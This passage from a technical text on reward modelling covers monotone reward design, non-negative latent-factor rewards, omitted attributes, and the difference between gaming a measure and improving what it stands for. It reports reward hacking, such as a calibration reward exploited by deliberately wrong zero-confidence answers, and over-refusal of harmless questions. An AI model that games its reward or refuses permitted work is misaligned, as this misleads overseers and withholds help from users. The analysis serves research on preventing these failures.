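Making the reward model more flexible does not reliably fix this failure. Ge and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry fitting does respect unanimity when each answer can receive any score, but scores fitted separately to each answer don't provide a score for a new one. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. For polynomials, the number of answers their construction needs grows with the degree, from 4 at degree 1 to 112 at degree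 10. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the failure extends to transformers, the networks behind language models.

The guarantee for weighted sums holds if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the feature differences all have the same length. A team can rescale the differences to equal length. Covering all directions evenly is harder because it requires many pairs in which one feature rises while another falls, and such pairs are scarce when features are correlated.

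Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often reversals happen in real data. They used rankings by groups of five people, with each group ordering four statements written by a language model. They then fitted a weighted sum of 768 text features to 500 such questions at a time. The Bradley-Terry fit reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. A method that directly penalises each violated preference reduced these rates to 0.44% and 1.72%. These rates come from the data used for fitting and concern agreement among five people, so they do not measure how often a reward penalises an intended feature.

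### Building the constraint in

The simplest way to guarantee monotonicity is to use named features and forbid negative weights. A rubric that adds up points for each criterion has this form. In the 40-pair example, the constrained fit sets b to 0 and a to 0.62. The reward now ignores clarity instead of penalising it, so a policy can give up all its clarity for a small gain in accuracy. A weight of exactly zero is a sign that the data favoured a negative weight and the constraint prevented it, so the team should collect pairs that vary only that feature.

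A neural network can be monotone too. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a fixed function to each result. If no weight is negative and the fixed function never decreases, raising an input cannot lower any output. A stack of such layers is also monotone, and this holds for every input, including ones far from anything the raters compared. Engineers can keep the weights positive under ordinary training by writing each one as exp(v) and adjusting v.

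The most common fixed function, ReLU, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. With ReLU and non-negative weights, the network is convex, so each further unit of a feature is worth at least as much as the one before. This rules out diminishing returns such as U = √x + √y. Convexity also makes over-optimisation worse, because a convex reward on a straight frontier always has a maximum at one end, such as (10, 0), the page of facts with no explanation.

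Taking the smallest of several increasing functions avoids this. For example, the lines (1 + x)/2 and 1 + x/4 both slope upwards, and the smaller of the two stays within 0.09 of √x between x = 1 and x = 4. A network can then take the largest of many such minima, which allows other monotone shapes.

The weights can also depend on the question, since a frightened patient may need more explanation than a pharmacist does. A second, unconstrained network can take the question as input and set the weights, provided that its outputs pass through exp to keep the weights positive. The reward is then monotone in the features for each question. A weaker method is to add a training penalty at sampled points where V slopes downwards, but this leaves the points between and beyond the samples unchecked.

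All these methods guarantee only that the score is monotone in the features. Someone still has to choose the features and build the programs that measure them.

### Non-negative latent factors

One way to avoid choosing features by hand is to let the network find them and constrain only what happens afterwards. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, built such a system, the Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model. For each answer, a language model computes 1,024 non-negative activations, θ, which represent how strongly each hidden factor is present. A second list, Φ, holds one non-negative weight for each factor and is the same for all answers. The reward is

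V = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

The values in both lists are uncertain, so the model represents them with probability distributions. Before training, each activation and each weight has a Gamma prior, a distribution over positive numbers. Duan and colleagues set both parameters of the prior to 1, which gives the density exp(−t) and makes small values the most likely. They want both lists to be sparse, with few factors active in any one answer and few with large weights overall. They hope that factors whose weights shrink towards zero will capture shortcuts such as length.

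Computing the updated distributions exactly is infeasible, so the network approximates them with Weibull distributions, another family over positive numbers. The network supplies a scale λ and a shape k for each distribution. To draw a value, it takes a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes λ(−ln(1 − u))^(1/k). This formula is smooth in λ and k, so ordinary gradient training can adjust both.

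Training maximises

E[ln P(preferred answer wins)] − η · KL(θ) − η · KL(Φ)

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability and each KL term measures how far a fitted distribution has moved from its prior. (These divergences concern factors and weights, not policies.) A larger η holds the model closer to the sparse prior, and Duan and colleagues settled on 0.00001. The method is cheap, adding 1.4% to the training time of a model with 8 billion parameters.

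### What the experiments found

Duan and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and the non-negative version on the same 40,000 comparisons, starting from Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each ranked correctly.

| Test pairs | Bradley-Terry | Non-negative factors |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training collection | 68.8 | 74.2 |
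| HHH Alignment (helpful, honest, harmless) | 70.3 | 83.6 |
| RewardBench | 64.5 | 72.5 |
| RM-Bench, hard subset | 33.6 | 36.3 |

In the hard subset of RM-Bench, the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The non-negative reward chose the worse answer in almost two out of three pairs, which is worse than chance, even though the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123 on this subset. The lower correlation is therefore not enough to show that length bias is gone.

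They also tested over-optimisation with best-of-n, using a larger reward model as the gold reward. The test used 1,000 prompts and up to 405 answers per prompt, which is a move of 5 nats. On the newer Gemma-2-2B, the answers chosen with the ordinary reward had the highest proxy scores of the methods compared but the lowest gold scores. Those chosen with the non-negative reward had the highest gold scores. This is the pattern one would hope for, but the results appear only as curves of normalised scores. Judging by its name, the gold model was also trained on the same feedback collection as the proxies, in which case it may share some of their errors.

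The reinforcement-learning results are weaker than reported. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models against their non-negative reward and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the starting models. But the starting models' averages do not match their individual scores, and correcting the averages reduces the gains to 7.5 and 0.2 points. About two-thirds of the larger gain comes from one trivia benchmark. For the other model, four of the five rival reward methods in the same table have higher recalculated averages than the non-negative reward.

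Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the first trained model and its starting model, and on average preferred the trained model in 51% of cases and the starting model in 31%. This is some evidence that training improved the answers, but neither this comparison nor a similar one with GPT-4.1 as judge includes a policy trained on an ordinary reward, so they cannot show that the non-negative design caused the improvement. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that η may need tuning and that long tasks, multi-turn conversations and tool use remain untested.

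### Monotone in the wrong things

This reward is monotone in its factors, but the network computes those factors itself, and a factor can represent anything, including the absence of something good.

The 40-pair example shows how little non-negativity rules out. The fitted reward was 0.84x − 0.29y, which penalises clarity. If clarity runs from 0 to 10, a network can compute the factor 10 − y, which is never negative, and the reward becomes

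0.84x + 0.29(10 − y)

Every factor and weight is now non-negative, and the score is monotone in both factors. Each answer's score has risen by the same 2.9, so the ranking is unchanged. The same rewriting works for any weighted sum of bounded features, so requiring non-negativity rules out none of these scores when the network can define its own factors. Any protection has to come from sparsity. Duan and colleagues present it as a strength that the language model beneath the factors can capture "non-monotonic preference interactions".

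Their factor 343 illustrates the problem. It is most active when the answer to "How do I blow up a balloon?" is a refusal. They asked GPT-5 to interpret the factor's most active examples, and it described needless refusals, harmful instructions and low-effort replies. The factor's weight is 0.0302, among the twenty largest, and its activation for the balloon refusal is 0.97, so it adds about 0.03 to that answer's score. Similar refusal factors appeared under other numbers when they repeated the training. Because no weight can be negative, the model cannot subtract points for a factor like this. Training can only shrink the factor's weight and let good answers score higher through other factors.

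### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough

Teams usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that it ranks as people did. In the 40-pair example, this test cannot detect the negative weight, because the fitted reward, like the true reward, scores the better answer higher in every (2, 2) pair and every (2, 1) pair. The two rewards therefore have the same accuracy on new pairs of these kinds.

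A reward model can also have high held-out accuracy despite a serious error, if the error is rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 from the starting policy contains a trick that the reward model scores above everything else. Only about 2 held-out pairs in 1,000 include such an answer, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Yet best-of-1,000 sampling will select an answer with the trick 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make every answer use the trick, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

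*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on benchmark pairs can mislead because, during training, the reward model scores only answers from the current policy. In controlled experiments, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Accuracy is therefore a good basis for rejecting a reward model but not for trusting one.

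### The paired-answer test

A direct check for monotonicity uses pairs of answers that differ in one respect. The tester takes an answer and improves one attribute, for example by correcting a wrong dose while keeping the wording and length the same. Someone who has not seen the scores confirms that the new version is better in that respect and no worse in any other. If the reward model gives the better version a lower score, the pair counts as a reversal. The tester counts ties separately, because they reveal attributes that do not affect the score.

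In the 40-pair example, every pair that improved clarity alone would be a reversal. The tester should report the reversal rate for each attribute separately, because a reward that always penalises clarity would have an overall rate of only 10% if clarity were one of ten attributes tested equally often. If none of n independent pairs is a reversal, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate of 1% for one attribute takes about 300 pairs with no reversals.

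The test has to change the text rather than the feature values, because a V that is monotone by construction always passes when only the feature values change. Changing the text also tests the programs that measure the features. For example, replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" makes an answer clearer, but a fact-checker that looks for medical terms may lower the accuracy score enough to outweigh the gain in clarity. Pairs like these are useful training data because they separate features that normally rise together, but a pair used for training no longer provides an independent test.

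A reward model that passes its tests before policy training needs testing again on the trained policy's answers. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness that refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals positively, while a second reward model, not used in training, scored them negatively. The problem did not arise on a dataset of harmful requests, where refusing was correct.

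Comparing scores with a second reward model is an easy way to find answers that deserve a closer look, though both models may miss the same flaws. The tester can then write new pairs to test whatever the policy has started to do. Few people would think of some of these pairs before training, such as a useful answer about yogurt and a refusal to discuss it.

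## Finding what the reward leaves out

The paired-answer test can show that a reward model ignores an attribute, but only if somebody thought to test that attribute. An ignored attribute can still get worse, even though the reward gives the policy no direct reason to lower it. The attributes share limited room, so the policy can raise the ones that count towards its score by giving up some of those that don't.

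Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, warned that a system optimising only some variables will often set the others "to extreme values". He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled this problem and proved when it occurs.

### A model of omission

An outcome in this model has L attributes, such as the accuracy, clarity and caution of a health answer. The true objective U is strictly increasing in all of them. The proxy reward V depends on fewer than L of them and is strictly increasing in those. We assume for now that each feature measures its attribute correctly.

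The resource limit on an outcome s is C(s) ≤ 0. C is also strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising any attribute uses resources and lowering it frees some. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. U, V and C are all continuous, with no jumps.

The model does not assume a particular training algorithm. The optimiser can take any path through feasible outcomes, as long as V eventually gets as high as the limit allows.

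### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

Theorem 1 states that if the optimiser settles at an outcome, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose the optimiser settles where some omitted attribute is above its floor.

1. Lower that attribute slightly. V does not depend on it, so V stays the same, but the outcome now uses fewer resources.
2. Use the freed resources to raise an included attribute slightly. Because C is continuous, a small enough increase stays within the limit.
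3. V is strictly increasing in the included attribute, so V is now higher than it was where the optimiser settled.

The original outcome therefore did not have the highest feasible V, and the optimiser would not have settled there.

This proof doesn't use U, so, as Neth points out, it also covers a proxy that merely correlates with what people care about. If people care only about x and the reward depends only on y, optimisation drives x to its floor, however closely x and y rose together beforehand.

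### When this does harm

An attribute can fall to its minimum without causing a disaster. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimisation makes U arbitrarily low.

The first condition is compactness. For any level of true value u, the set of outcomes that satisfy the resource limit and are worth at least u, ignoring the floors, must be closed and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must either break the resource limit or bring the true value below u, so gains in some attributes cannot make up for an unlimited loss in another.

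The other condition is a low enough floor. If compactness holds, then for any u, any proxy of this kind and any omitted attribute, there is a threshold such that U ends at u or lower if the attribute's floor is below it. Among the outcomes worth at least u, one has the highest V. From there, if the floor permits, the optimiser can lower the omitted attribute and raise an included one, which gives a higher V than any outcome worth at least u. Compactness is also necessary, since without it the guarantee fails for some proxy.

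Neth shows how much the outcome depends on the floor. In his example, 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, U is x + y, and V is x. With a floor of zero, the optimiser ends at about (4.25, 0), where U is 4.25. That is worse than starting at (3, 3) but better than starting at (2, 2). If y could fall to −10, the optimiser would end at about (4.32, −10), where U is −5.7, worse than either start. In a health answer, the number of sources cannot fall below zero, and many good answers cite none. Caution has a much lower floor, because an answer can tell someone to ignore the symptoms of a stroke.

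Neth also objects that compactness rules out any U with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly do harm even when U has one. He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every feasible outcome with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. By Theorem 1, optimisation must then end with a lower U than it started with. This condition is more useful to a builder than compactness because people can judge it by looking at answers.

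### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. Users have finite attention and the screen has finite space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest of all. The designers choose to reward revenue and quality, so V is the sum of those two. With every floor at zero, the optimiser could take this path:

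| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | V | U |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

V rises throughout, while U rises to 20 and then falls. The optimiser gives up one unit of diversity for each unit of revenue at (5, 5, 5, 5), but seven at (7, 7, 1, 1). As V rises by its last 0.14, U falls by 1.86, from its starting value to clearly below it. The end point is still on the frontier, so a check for dominated outcomes would not flag it.

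Choosing a different pair of attributes would not help, since the sum of any two leads to a U of 14.1. Rewarding only one attribute leads to 10, and rewarding three leads to 17.3, which is better than the start. An incomplete reward can therefore still be worth optimising fully. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but a sum of squares increases only for values of zero or more. Theorem 1 applies with floors at zero, but the unlimited losses of Theorem 2 cannot occur here.)

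Actual Balance fails in this example even though optimisation does harm. An outcome with no well-being can still be worth 17.3, more than the start's 16, if the other three attributes are 5.77 each. It is enough to require the weaker condition that every feasible outcome with *all* the omitted attributes at their floors is worse than the start. The best such outcome here is worth 14.1, so the example meets this condition.

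Neth also suggests comparing the end point with the best feasible outcome, to see how much U would be worth giving up to avoid the proxy. Here the difference is 5.9, so the designers should measure and reward all four attributes if they can do so with a loss of less than 5.9 in U.

### When omission costs nothing

Now suppose that U is still the sum of the four attributes, but the resource limit now caps that same sum at 16. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the same proxy leads to an outcome such as (8, 8, 0, 0). Theorem 1 still holds, since diversity and well-being have fallen to zero, but U is 16 both before and after. Each unit lost from one attribute frees the resources for a unit of another that people value equally. Compactness fails because this exchange could continue forever without lowering U.

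*When Goodharting is optimal* makes the related argument that some behaviour that looks like a clear Goodhart failure is optimal. It distinguishes linear from diminishing returns, but linear returns alone do not make it safe to leave a feature out of the reward. In another of Neth's examples, U is x + 2y and x + y can be at most 5. Rewarding only y leads to (0, 5), where U is 10, its maximum. Rewarding only x leads to (5, 0), where U is 5, the lowest value possible when all the resources are used.

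### Which attributes to include

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture this difference with a quantity they call sensitivity, the marginal value of an attribute per unit of resource:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In Neth's example, the sensitivity is 2 for y and 1 for x at every point. In the recommender, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so it falls as the attribute rises. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so rewarding revenue and quality is the right choice at first. All four sensitivities are 0.1 at (5, 5, 5, 5). At (7, 7, 1, 1), the sensitivity is 0.07 for revenue and quality and 0.5 for diversity and well-being.

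Sensitivity can fall because people value each additional unit less or because each one costs more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and tends to zero. The proof also assumes that U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and that each attribute's marginal cost stays above some positive minimum.

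A team can estimate sensitivity for written answers by treating length as the resource. A writer adds 50 words to the same answer in several ways, improving a different attribute each time, and raters judge which additions helped most. If the reward can include only a few attributes and the team plans only light optimisation, the team should choose the attributes that those additions improved.

This ranking is a poor guide to hard optimisation because it describes only the starting point. Suppose the starting policy nearly always tells readers when to see a doctor. Another 50 words of this advice would add little, so the attribute has low sensitivity and looks safe to leave out of the reward. But an answer without the advice could be far worse than the current one. Designers are most likely to overlook the attributes that the starting policy already handles well, which are also the ones an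 optimiser has the most room to reduce.

### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

One remedy in the paper is to prevent the optimiser from changing the omitted attributes. Let V equal U with every omitted attribute fixed at its starting value. V then has the same value as U for every outcome the optimiser can reach, so any gain in V is an equal gain in U.

This is safe, but it may achieve little. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 resource units, so holding them fixed leaves no room to improve anything else. From (1, 1, 5, 5), the system can reach (5, 5, 5, 5) under the same rule, raising U from 12 to 20.

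The remedy also assumes that the designer knows how U trades the included attributes off against each other, and that the system can hold steady a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that existing methods, which limit changes to the world as a whole, are unlikely to make this easy.

### Updating the proxy at intervals

The other remedy is to change the proxy during training. At regular intervals, a person looks at the current outcome and either supplies a new proxy or stops the optimiser. Without further assumptions, stopping immediately and gaining nothing gives the best guarantee, because an optimiser could destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in V before anyone looked.

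Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for included ones. Theorem 3 then applies when V includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities and treats the others as fixed at their current values. Within some neighbourhood of the current outcome, any efficient change that raises V also raises U. Such a change moves resources from attributes where they are worth less to attributes where they are worth more, and over a short enough distance the gain outweighs any change in the sensitivities.

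If each interval is short enough for the outcome to stay within the neighbourhood, U keeps improving. But the process can stop before it reaches the best outcome. For example, suppose the recommender is at (4, 4, 4, 7.21), where U is 19.2, and the proxy can include only two attributes. Three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so there is no unique top pair to choose.

Combining the two remedies solves this. At each interval, the proxy includes the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the system holds the rest fixed. Starting from (4, 4, 4, 7.21), the first update leads to (5.83, 4, 4, 5.83), the second to (5, 5, 4, 5.83) and the third to (5, 5, 5, 5), the best feasible outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method converges to an optimum if U is concave and C is convex, so that returns never increase and marginal costs never fall.

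Neth objects that anyone who can measure every attribute and its sensitivity hardly needs a proxy. This is a serious problem if an attribute is impossible to measure, but many attributes just take a lot of work to measure. Clinicians cannot score millions of answers during training, but they can score 400 every week. As a fallback, Neth suggests that people stop optimizing whenever U starts to fall and then look for a better proxy. They would need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, though he warns that harm may appear late or have other causes.

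The efficiency assumption is harder to defend, because training changes weights that affect many attributes at once and can damage an omitted attribute without any gain in V. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the remedy also requires that the system not interfere with the updates.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes training workflows that already retrain the reward model repeatedly. Retraining resembles updating the proxy, but it corrects an omission only if raters see answers from the current policy and notice what is missing from them.

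### How far this applies to learned rewards

A learned reward model takes the whole answer as input, so it rarely leaves an attribute out completely. It is more likely to give the attribute too little weight. This weakens the result of Theorem 1, but optimising the proxy can still lower U. If the recommender's proxy gave diversity and well-being a tenth of the weight of the other attributes, the optimiser would end at (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), where U would be 15.5, still below its starting value.

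*AutoRule* (2025) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning with answer length as the only reward performed about as well as training on a learned reward model. This suggests that anything else the reward model measured added little, though it doesn't prove that the model measured only length.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) also provides some evidence of optimisation running into a resource limit. Training pushed a legal-reasoning model to the limit on answer length. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Reaching the length limit fits Theorem 1, but the true reward did not collapse, so the optimisation was wasted rather than increasingly harmful.

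A cleaner test is to reward one attribute and measure another. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) did this with Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, on mathematics problems. The two attributes were accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On the easier problems, the model trained only for correctness got 56% right but had an average confidence of about 93%, a calibration error of 37 percentage points. The model trained only on a calibration score had an error of less than 1 point but got just 1.7% right, because a wrong answer given with almost no confidence is well calibrated. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on one attribute and very badly on the other, though these final results do not show how much of the overconfidence was there before training.

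### Adding a missing attribute

The obvious response is to reward both attributes. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score, (q − a)², where q is the model's stated confidence and a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. On a toy prediction task, a model trained with this reward was right 34.4% of the time and was well calibrated. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty reduced accuracy to zero, because the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence on nearly every task.

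If the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right and it reports that confidence, the guess scores 0.3² = 0.09 on average with the Brier penalty. This is more than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer reported with zero confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, the guess averages 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, so the deliberately wrong answer scores higher, as it does whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the Brier penalty's upper limit, which the logarithmic penalty lacks. Both rewards increase with correctness and with better calibration, so checking for monotonicity would not have shown which one rewards deliberately wrong answers.

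*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a different penalty, |q − a|, where q is the probability the model gives its chosen answer and a is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This would encourage overconfidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 but only 0.30 at a confidence of 1. The paper notes that any such penalty requires a known right answer, which open-ended questions often don't have.

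### Objections to the model

Real training runs stop before V reaches its maximum, and the theorems describe only the end point. In the recommender example, after the first 99% of the available gain in V, U is still no lower than it was at the start. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that some errors in a reward do little harm during training. Answers that score below the policy's initial average generally do not become more common, so it rarely matters if their scores are wrong. This is a good reason not to expect every omission to be disastrous. But the dangerous answers lack something important and still score well, so training makes them more common.

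The theorems also assume that V never stops rising. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that omitted variables may not go to extremes if the scored ones need only reach ordinary values. For example, a recommender that earned nothing for revenue or quality above 6 could stop at (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), where U is 19.5. Such a reward is still monotone but not strictly increasing, so Theorem 1 does not apply. As the post's title suggests, though, if outcomes vary, the optimiser can still gain by spending more resources to make sure it reaches the cap every time.

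Another assumption is that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources, but sometimes it reduces them. If users leave a platform when its content becomes too repetitive, cutting diversity also cuts revenue, so optimizing the reward preserves diversity up to a point even though the reward doesn't measure it.

Listing more attributes may not be enough to avoid the problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies systems that pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes, including objectives learned from people's choices. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system produces catastrophic outcomes unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about U. A rater's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so 40,000 comparisons supply at most 40,000 bits. The paper's result assumes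 that the system finds the best possible policy for its objective, which is a much stronger assumption than a short training run needs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective, so a longer list is still worth having for current systems.

### Listing and tracking omissions

The model suggests a procedure that a team can start before training.

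1. **Collect candidates.** Ask raters to give reasons for their picks, and ask specialists what would make them reject an answer that scores well. Read users' complaints. Add every attribute that produced ties in the paired-answer test.
2. **Ask what each attribute costs.** If removing it would leave more room for something the reward counts, an optimiser has a reason to remove it. Warnings, qualifications and admissions of ignorance all take up words, so they belong near the top of the list.
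3. **Test the floor.** Write answers that lack the attribute but do as well as possible on everything the reward measures. Ask people to compare them with the starting policy's answers. If people consistently prefer the starting answers, Actual Balance probably holds. The team should then add the attribute to the reward or find a way to hold it steady.
4. **Measure before training and at intervals.** Use the same prompts each time, and have people judge the attribute directly. With 400 answers, the margin of error on a yes-or-no attribute is at most about 5 percentage points. Include some of the highest-scoring answers as a separate group, because training will make answers like them more common.
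5. **Re-estimate sensitivity when an attribute falls.** A fall is not always bad. Diversity in the recommender drops from 7 to 5 while U reaches its maximum. But if people now value an omitted attribute more per word than an included one, the team should change the reward or stop training.

The team should track the omitted attributes separately, not just overall quality. In the recommender example, U is still rising between V = 2 and V = 10, so tracking U alone would miss that diversity and well-being have already lost more than a quarter of their value. The team should also check more often as V levels off, since the steepest losses come at the end.

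The usual training charts cannot replace these measurements. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the reward and the KL divergence can both look normal while quality falls, and that teams often skip a separate evaluation or run it only on the final model.

No list will be complete, so some reviewers should work without it. They can compare answers from the starting policy and the current one, without knowing which is which, and write down anything one answer does worse than the other. If several reviewers find the current policy's answers worse in the same way, the team should add that attribute to the list and measure it on answers saved from earlier checks to find out when the decline began.

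## Finding features that can rise without the quality they stand for

A reward can fail even if every attribute has its own feature and every feature rises when its attribute improves, because a feature may also rise for other reasons. A count of sources, for example, rises with better evidence but also with irrelevant papers, which are easier to add. Training a system on this score gives it no incentive to find better evidence instead. Economists studied this problem long before reward models existed, because employers also pay for what they can measure.

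### Paying for measured performance

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who gives a worker several tasks. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics feared they would teach what the test covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

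In the model, the worker chooses an amount of effort t for each task, at a personal cost C(t). The employer gains B(t) but pays according to measurements, whose average values are μ(t), at rates p. The worker therefore chooses t to maximise

p·μ(t) − C(t)

The employer's benefit B does not appear in this expression. It corresponds to U, and the wage corresponds to V. If the cost depends only on total effort, a higher rate for one task draws effort away from the others. (Workers who dislike risk also dislike noisy pay, but Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their argument does not depend on this.)

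The best contract can be a fixed wage, even when some of the work is easy to measure. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentive should be for any other task that competes with it for the worker's attention. An employer can restrict the competing activities instead of paying more for the one it wants.

The neglected tasks in the teaching example are omitted attributes. But the model also allows an activity the employer does not want, such as manipulating the accounts, to raise a measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. The test was meant to measure those skills, but leaked answers raise the scores without improving the skills.

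Two recent papers apply the multitask model to AI. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats the AI system as the worker. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) gives that role to an AI laboratory that divides its effort among activities such as pretraining and fine-tuning to raise a benchmark score.

### A model of effort and features

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a rule that takes only features as input can still bring about the effort its designer wants. Improvement is effort that raises a feature by improving the quality it stands for, while gaming raises the feature without improving that quality. The designer cannot tell from a high feature value which kind of effort produced it.

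In their model, an agent divides a budget B of effort among m actions, putting xⱼ into action j. (B is now the budget, not the employer's benefit.) Feature i is then

Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + … + αₘᵢxₘ)

where αⱼᵢ, which is never negative, is the amount that a unit of action j contributes to feature i. Each function fᵢ is strictly increasing and may have diminishing returns. The reward V depends only on the features, and the agent chooses the efforts that make V as high as possible.

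Kleinberg and Raghavan consider only monotone rules, because the desired effort raises features too, and a rule that penalized high values would discourage it. They also require that at every point there is some feature whose increase strictly raises the score V, so the agent always has a use for spare effort.

They reject two simple ways to prevent gaming. Keeping the rule secret rarely works for long, because people can infer it from the decisions they observe. Basing the rule only on things people can't change would prevent gaming, but it would also give them no reason to improve.

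### The student who can study or cheat

Their main example is a student whose grade combines a test mark and a homework mark. Suppose the student has 10 hours. Each hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, each hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test mark, and each hour of copying homework answers adds 3 points to the homework mark. The teacher gives the test a weight of w and the homework 1 − w.

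| One hour of | Test mark | Homework mark | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | +2 | +2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | +3 | 0 | 3w |
| Copying homework | 0 | +3 | 3(1 − w) |

Studying raises the grade fastest if 3w and 3(1 − w) are both below 2, so each weight must be between 1/3 and 2/3. With equal weights, an hour of studying adds 2 to the grade and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating on it adds 2.4. Cheating is the fastest way to raise either mark by itself, but studying can raise the grade faster because it raises both marks.

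Now suppose that each kind of cheating adds 5. For studying to win or tie, 5w and 5(1 − w) must both be at most 2, so neither weight can exceed 0.4. The weights would then add up to at most 0.8, but they have to add up to 1, so no weighted sum works.

A more elaborate rule would not work either. Ten hours of studying gives marks of (20, 20), while five hours of each kind of cheating gives (25, 25). The dishonest result dominates the honest one, so every strictly increasing reward scores it higher. Even a grade equal to the lower of the two marks rises from 20 to 25. Dominance is the only comparison a designer can trust whatever the weights when features measure their attributes correctly, but here it guarantees that the reward ranks the two students wrongly.

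### How cheaply other actions can replace the wanted one

Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this comparison into a general test. The substitutability of action j, written κⱼ, is the least total effort that raises every feature by at least as much as one unit of action j does, before the functions fᵢ apply:

κⱼ = minimum of y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ, subject to
α₁ᵢy₁ + α₂ᵢy₂ + … + αₘᵢyₘ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every feature i, with no yₖ negative

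This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The answer is never more than 1, because one unit of action j can always replace itself.

When cheating adds 3, matching an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of each kind of cheating, or 80 minutes in all. Studying is faster, so κ is 1. When cheating adds 5, matching that hour takes 24 minutes of each kind, or 48 minutes in all, so κ is 0.8.

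By Lemma 6, if κⱼ is less than 1, the agent puts no effort into action j under any monotone rule that meets the extra condition. The proof starts with any plan that puts some effort xⱼ into action j.

1. Replace each unit of that effort with the cheapest substitute, which consists of yₖ units of each action k.
2. By the constraints, the sum inside each fᵢ is at least as large as before. Each fᵢ is increasing, so no feature falls, and V is monotone, so V does not fall.
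3. The new plan uses less effort than the old one. The saving is (1 − κⱼ)xⱼ.
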